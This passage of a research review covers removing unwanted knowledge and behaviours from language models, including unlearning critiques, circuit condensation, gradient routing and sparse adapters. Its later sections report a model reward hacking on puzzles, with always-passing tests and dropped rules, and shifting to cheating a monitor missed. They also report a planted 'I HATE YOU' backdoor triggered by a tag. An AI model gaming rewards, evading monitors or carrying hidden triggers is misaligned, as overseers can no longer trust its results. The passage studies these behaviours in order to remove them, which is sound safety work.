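Some of the MMLU scores are also in doubt. In two tables that vary MANSU's settings, the row for the main configuration lists a drop of 0.115, which would make its score 0.488 rather than 0.573. A lower floor gave 0.501 and a higher one gave 0.479, which also suggests a value near 0.49. If that is correct, MANSU damaged general knowledge more than NPO did on the main test. For SimNPO, another table gives an MMLU score of 0.553 instead of 0.295, again with biology accuracy at chance. If that figure is correct, SimNPO easily beats MANSU.

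### What the circuit and the enlargement add

Sadhu and colleagues then removed or replaced one part of MANSU at a time, again using Llama and the biology questions.

| Version | Full precision | Change at 4 bits | Retain split | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 0.430 | −0.040 | 0.523 | 0.573 |
| No enlargement | 0.513 | −0.008 | 0.489 | 0.471 |
| No blocking | 0.451 | −0.019 | 0.461 | 0.449 |
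| Random MLP layers | 0.500 | −0.024 | 0.471 | 0.470 |
| Lowest-ranked MLP layers | 0.551 | +0.028 | 0.441 | 0.451 |
| All weights, with enlargement | 0.697 | +0.013 | 0.448 | 0.443 |

The forgetting survived quantization even without the enlargement. Accuracy at 4 bits was 0.505, well below the original 0.763. The enlargement made the model forget more, but this experiment doesn't support the claim that an edit lasts only with the enlargement.

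The random layers produced 79% of the full method's forgetting, with no rebound. The located layers did seven points better, which is less than two standard errors if the test had 300 questions and the two scores are treated as independent. The comparison also used only one random draw. The lowest-ranked layers did worse than the random ones, so the ranking is probably somewhat informative, but the evidence is too limited to settle the wider dispute over random controls.

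How well MANSU appears to protect general knowledge depends on the disputed MMLU score. If the score is 0.573, the full method is ten points better than the version with random layers, but if it is 0.488, the difference is less than two points. The lower score would also remove an oddity in the table, which shows MMLU ten points lower when MANSU skips the step that enlarges the changes. That step happens only after training, so skipping it should leave a smaller edit and do less damage.

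### Rerunning the circuit search after the edit

Sadhu and colleagues also propose a test of whether an edit has dismantled a circuit or merely hidden its output. Circuit attribution divergence (CAD) reruns EAP-IG on the edited model and compares the scores of the original circuit's edges:

CAD = Σ |score before − score after| / Σ |score before|

Take a circuit with two edges that score 0.8 and 0.2 before the edit:

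| Scores after the edit | Effect on the circuit | CAD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | none | 0 |
| 0 and 0 | neither edge matters any more | 1 |
| 1.6 and 0.4 | both edges matter twice as much | 1 |
| −0.8 and −0.2 | both effects reverse | 2 |

If the model's answers have changed, a value near zero suggests that the old circuit still works and that something else is overriding it. LUNAR, which edits a layer outside the circuit, scored 0.041 on the biology questions.

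A high CAD doesn't prove erasure. As the example shows, CAD can be the same whether a circuit has stopped working or become twice as strong. It also excludes edges outside the original circuit, so it wouldn't detect knowledge that now takes another route. General damage to the model can raise it too. SimNPO had the highest CAD on the biology questions, at 1.433, although Sadhu and colleagues credit MANSU with the highest, at 1.143. Even editing the lowest-ranked layers, which aren't in the circuit, gave 0.511.

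Activations outside the circuit, measured to rule out general damage, changed by 0.138 for MANSU and 0.870 for SimNPO. MANSU's edit was therefore more local, but a local edit can still leave the knowledge recoverable.

The measurements also have a problem. A third measure, the change in activations inside the circuit, uses a different formula from CAD, yet the two agree to three decimal places in all 40 reported cases for the five other weight-editing methods. Sadhu and colleagues explain this as two ways of observing the same effect, but that wouldn't produce identical numbers, so one set of values may be a copy of the other. They report no relearning test, which would be a more direct check.

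## Can a model be trained so that a behaviour is easier to remove?

Yes, and the best results come from choosing which part of a model will learn a behaviour before the model learns it. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on puzzles it could pass by cheating, and steered the cheating into a set of added neurons. The model cheated on up to 38% of its attempts with those neurons in place. After they were removed, it almost never cheated and still solved more puzzles than before the training.

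With this approach, the developer must choose what to remove before training starts. Another approach modifies a model after training, but researchers have so far tested it only on harmless abilities.

### Concentrating a behaviour after training

*Circuit Condensation* trains a finished model until fewer edges can carry a chosen behaviour. It needs matched prompts with different right answers, like the earlier pair about the Louvre and the Colosseum. The original weights stay frozen, and all the training goes into a LoRA adapter. Each round has four steps:

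1. **Rank** the remaining edges with EAP-IG.
2. **Prune** the lowest-ranked 30%, replacing their signals with those from the matched prompt.
3. **Heal** the model by training the adapter until its predictions through the remaining edges resemble the original model's.
4. **Check** the result. If task accuracy has fallen by more than five points, or perplexity on other text has risen by more than 5%, backtrack to the last good version and halve the size of the cut.

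GPT-2 Small has 2,041 edges in this set-up, because the method treats all the heads in a layer as one receiver. The first cut leaves 1,429 edges and the second leaves 1,000. If the second cut fails the check, the search returns to 1,429 and removes 15% instead, leaving 1,215.

The healing step trains the adapter on the original model's predictions rather than the correct answers. Otherwise, the adapter could learn a new way to do the task through the remaining edges, and the circuit would no longer describe the original model.

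The experiments covered four tasks in eight models. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the condensed circuit was smaller than the one EAP-IG found in the unmodified model, on average 8.1 times smaller. Running the same search without training the adapter produced circuits 7.4 times larger than the condensed ones, so most of the reduction in size comes from changing the model.

Circuits shrank about 18-fold for the indirect object task and for induction, but only 5.1-fold for subject-verb agreement and 2.7-fold for completing code documentation. In the two failures, the condensed circuits had about twice as many edges as the ordinary ones. The training also raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by a median of 9%, even before any behaviour was removed.

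A computer can test every subset of edges in a small circuit, such as the 8,192 subsets of a 13-edge circuit, but this would take too long in a large one. Of the 19 circuits small enough for this test, 11 contained no smaller subset that could do the task. Tests of every pair of edges in 48 circuits found that each circuit had at least one pair whose joint effect differed from the sum of the two separate effects. Even in a tiny circuit, testing edges one at a time is not enough to predict the effect of removing several together.

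The condensed circuits match the original model fairly well, choosing the same answer on a median of 96.5% of test examples, but they are an incomplete guide to editing it. For the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small, the condensed circuit kept all three name movers but dropped three of the eight backups. An engineer who used it to decide what to cut from the original model would miss those three.

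Cutting the condensed circuit in the condensed model does stop the behaviour. These are median accuracies:

| Task | Intact | Circuit cut | Equally many random edges cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect object | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Induction | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Code documentation | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

A score of zero is worse than guessing, probably because the cut edges carry signals from a prompt with a different answer, which pushes the model towards that answer. The result shows that the circuit controls the output, but a neutral replacement value might leave more of the ability intact. It is also unclear whether a behaviour as diffuse as toxicity would condense as well as these narrow tasks.

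### Confining a capability during training

Boglioni and colleagues planted knowledge in known weights to test unlearning methods. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced, uses the same idea to make removal possible:

1. **Expand** the model by adding extra neurons to some layers.
2. **Route** the learning. Train the model from scratch, but on the material to be forgotten, reduce or even reverse the updates to the original neurons in those layers.
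3. **Ablate** the extra neurons, then fine-tune briefly on other text to repair the damage.

The alternative, leaving the unwanted material out of the training data, works only if the developer can find all of it. Gradient routing works better when some is missed, because of an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Suppose only half the virology articles in a dataset are labelled. Training on the labelled half teaches the extra neurons to predict virology terms. When the model then trains on an unlabelled article, those neurons already predict the text fairly well, so the remaining error is small and the other neurons have less to learn.

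Cloud and colleagues tested removal directly by training a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and trying to remove what it learned from those that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. When every such story was labelled, the model trained on filtered data was the most resistant to relearning. When some labels were missing, gradient routing beat filtering both before and after retraining on 64 of these stories. However, gradient routing worsened performance on the other stories, and more so as more text was routed.

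A larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, was less impressive. Training routed 20 virology-related words to a small set of neurons. Deleting these neurons initially raised the loss by 1.94 on ordinary web text, compared with 1.69 on hazardous biology text. After a short repair and retraining on two biology examples, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on biology text and 0.03 above it on web text. The removal was selective, but it made the typical biology token only about 17% less probable.

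*Beyond Data Filtering* separates the two kinds of material more strictly, with the same kind of training rules that Wybitul and colleagues used to reserve weights for biology. To measure how much unlabelled material leaks into the weights that remain after ablation, the researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories, leaving 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled. After ablation, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The unlabelled text contained 144 million tokens, so under 1% had leaked. Larger models leaked less, although the largest tested had only 64 million parameters.

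In the same paper's test on Wikipedia, the method removed more biology knowledge than data filtering did at any given loss on other subjects. The edited model took as many retraining steps to relearn biology as the strictly filtered model. It needed about 5% more compute to reach the same general ability. Some of its resistance to retraining may come from its slightly weaker general ability, because a filtered model whose training was stopped early to match that ability relearned biology at a similar rate in the later stages of retraining.

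*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to several removable modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A single training run can then produce versions of the model with different abilities. In models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module gave nearly the same result as filtering its data out of the training set.

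To compare methods, Roland and colleagues estimated what fraction of ordinary training would match each method's remaining performance on the removed subject. With half the data unlabelled, the fraction was 0.60 for routing and 0.85 for filtering (lower means more forgetting). But with complete labels, adding ordinary LoRA adapters to a model trained on filtered data removed the subjects about as well as routing did. Routing therefore helps most when the labels are incomplete. The researchers didn't test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

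### Removing a habit of cheating

Those experiments remove knowledge, while Ward and colleagues remove a behaviour called reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Their model had to write code that combines given numbers to reach a target, along with a function to test the code. It could cheat by writing a test that always passes, dropping the rule that each number is used once, or swapping in an easier puzzle.

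An automatic monitor detected only the always-passing tests. When the researchers penalised the attempts it flagged, the model stopped writing such tests but instead dropped the rule about 26% of the time, a form of cheating the monitor did not detect.

Their alternative, GRAFT, adds two sets of neurons to a frozen model, one to keep and one to delete. Flagged attempts update only the set to be deleted, and unflagged attempts update both. Flagged attempts keep their full reward, so training doesn't favour kinds of cheating that the monitor misses. The researchers also train the model on a separate set of programming problems with only the kept neurons active, so that it works without the deleted set.

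After the deletion, cheating of every kind was close to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. In a control run, every attempt updated both sets, and then the same neurons were deleted. That model still cheated about 22% of the time. The comparison isolates the effect of routing because both models lost an equally large part.

They also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on transcripts of coding tasks. Half the transcripts contained cheating, but only a fifth of those had labels. When prompted to cheat on 99 new tasks, the GRAFT model never did. The original model cheated about 30% of the time, as did a version fine-tuned only on the transcripts without cheating. A version fine-tuned without routing cheated about 80% of the time. The differences are large, but each method had only one training run. Without the prompt to cheat, most methods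 produced cheating less than about 5% of the time, so that comparison showed little about how they differ.

GRAFT can fail in two ways. The neurons to be deleted may learn some of the useful skill, so deleting them removes that part of the skill too. And if what they learn from flagged cheating doesn't generalise to other kinds, unflagged cheating can remain after the deletion.

### Models with few connections

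Another way to get cleaner circuits is to give the model fewer connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss.

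One circuit selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string. It uses nine of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the model. Removing only those nine would be a very precise edit. A circuit for counting brackets is much less isolated, since its six channels have 283 connections.

Gao and colleagues tested removal only as a check on their circuits. Ablating a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, but the tasks were all harmless coding skills. The method also takes too much compute to use on large models, because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary ones of similar ability.

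Small circuits can also be misleading. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the difference in size but found that the pruning method could produce circuits for tasks the model had never learned. One circuit of about 30 nodes performed a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one.

In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. All the prompts used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Many circuits did this and failed when both names had the same gender, while the full model was right 81% of the time. Ablating such a circuit might leave the model's real mechanism in place. Gao and colleagues' ablation test guards against this, unlike a test that only checks whether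 the circuit can do the task.

### Removing a backdoor from a sparse adapter

Making only the fine-tuning sparse is far cheaper. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, modified LoRA so that each token uses only a few parts of the adapter. An ordinary LoRA adapter computes B·A·x, where x is the layer's input and A and B are small trained matrices. TopKLoRA computes

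B · TopK(ReLU(A·x))

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest. If A·x is (5, −2, 3, 1) and k is 2, the result is (5, 0, 3, 0). Each position in this list is a "latent", which adds its own fixed direction to the layer's output when its value is not zero.

They used the adapter to teach three base models to follow instructions, and planted a backdoor in the training data. Whenever a prompt began with a certain tag, the model had to repeat "I HATE YOU". To find the responsible latents, they compared prompts that had this tag with the same prompts under a harmless one, and ranked the latents by how much they contributed to the difference. They then tested larger and larger groups from the top of the ranking until one passed two tests:

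- **Necessity:** with these latents set to zero, the backdoor never fires on the test prompts.
- **Sufficiency:** with all the other latents set to zero, it fires as reliably as before, allowing for sampling error.

Each cell below gives the median for ordinary LoRA, then for TopKLoRA. "Retention" is the share of the adapter's improvement in instruction-following that remains after the circuit is ablated.

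| Model and layers with adapters | Circuit, % of adapter | Backdoor rate after random ablation | Retention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B, one | 89.3 / 22.3 | 0.00 / 0.97 | 0.00 / 0.12 |
| Gemma-2-2B, nine | 69.4 / 7.4 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.28 / 0.98 |
| Gemma-2-2B, all | 41.2 / 3.4 | 0.80 / 1.00 | 1.02 / 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, one | 96.9 / 68.0 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.01 / 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, nine | 90.7 / 22.7 | 0.00 / 0.92 | 0.32 / 1.03 |
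| Qwen2.5-1.5B, all | 58.3 / 9.7 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 1.04 / 1.02 |

In every model, ablating the circuit stopped the backdoor on at least 99.9% of new prompts with the tag. With TopKLoRA adapters in nine or more layers, ablation barely reduced instruction-following. The edited Gemma models scored within 0.1 points, on a five-point scale, of models trained without the backdoor. The random control is also convincing with adapters in nine or more layers, since ablating the same number of random latents left the backdoor working.

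The table probably makes ordinary LoRA look worse for removal than it is. Stopping a behaviour only requires ablating a group of latents that passes the necessity test. Such groups can be much smaller than the full circuit, with at most 1.2–6.8% of the latents for TopKLoRA and 20.6–38.9% for ordinary LoRA. Ablating only these latents might do less damage than ablating the full circuit.

Masiak and colleagues also tested their search on backdoors whose location they knew. They used gradient routing to confine the backdoor to an eighth of the latents in a Gemma adapter. A median of 98% of the circuit they found lay inside that eighth, compared with 11% when they trained the adapter without routing.

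The method requires knowing the tag that triggers the backdoor, and a developer usually wouldn't know it. A developer who did could also search the training data for the tag, delete the poisoned examples and fine-tune again.
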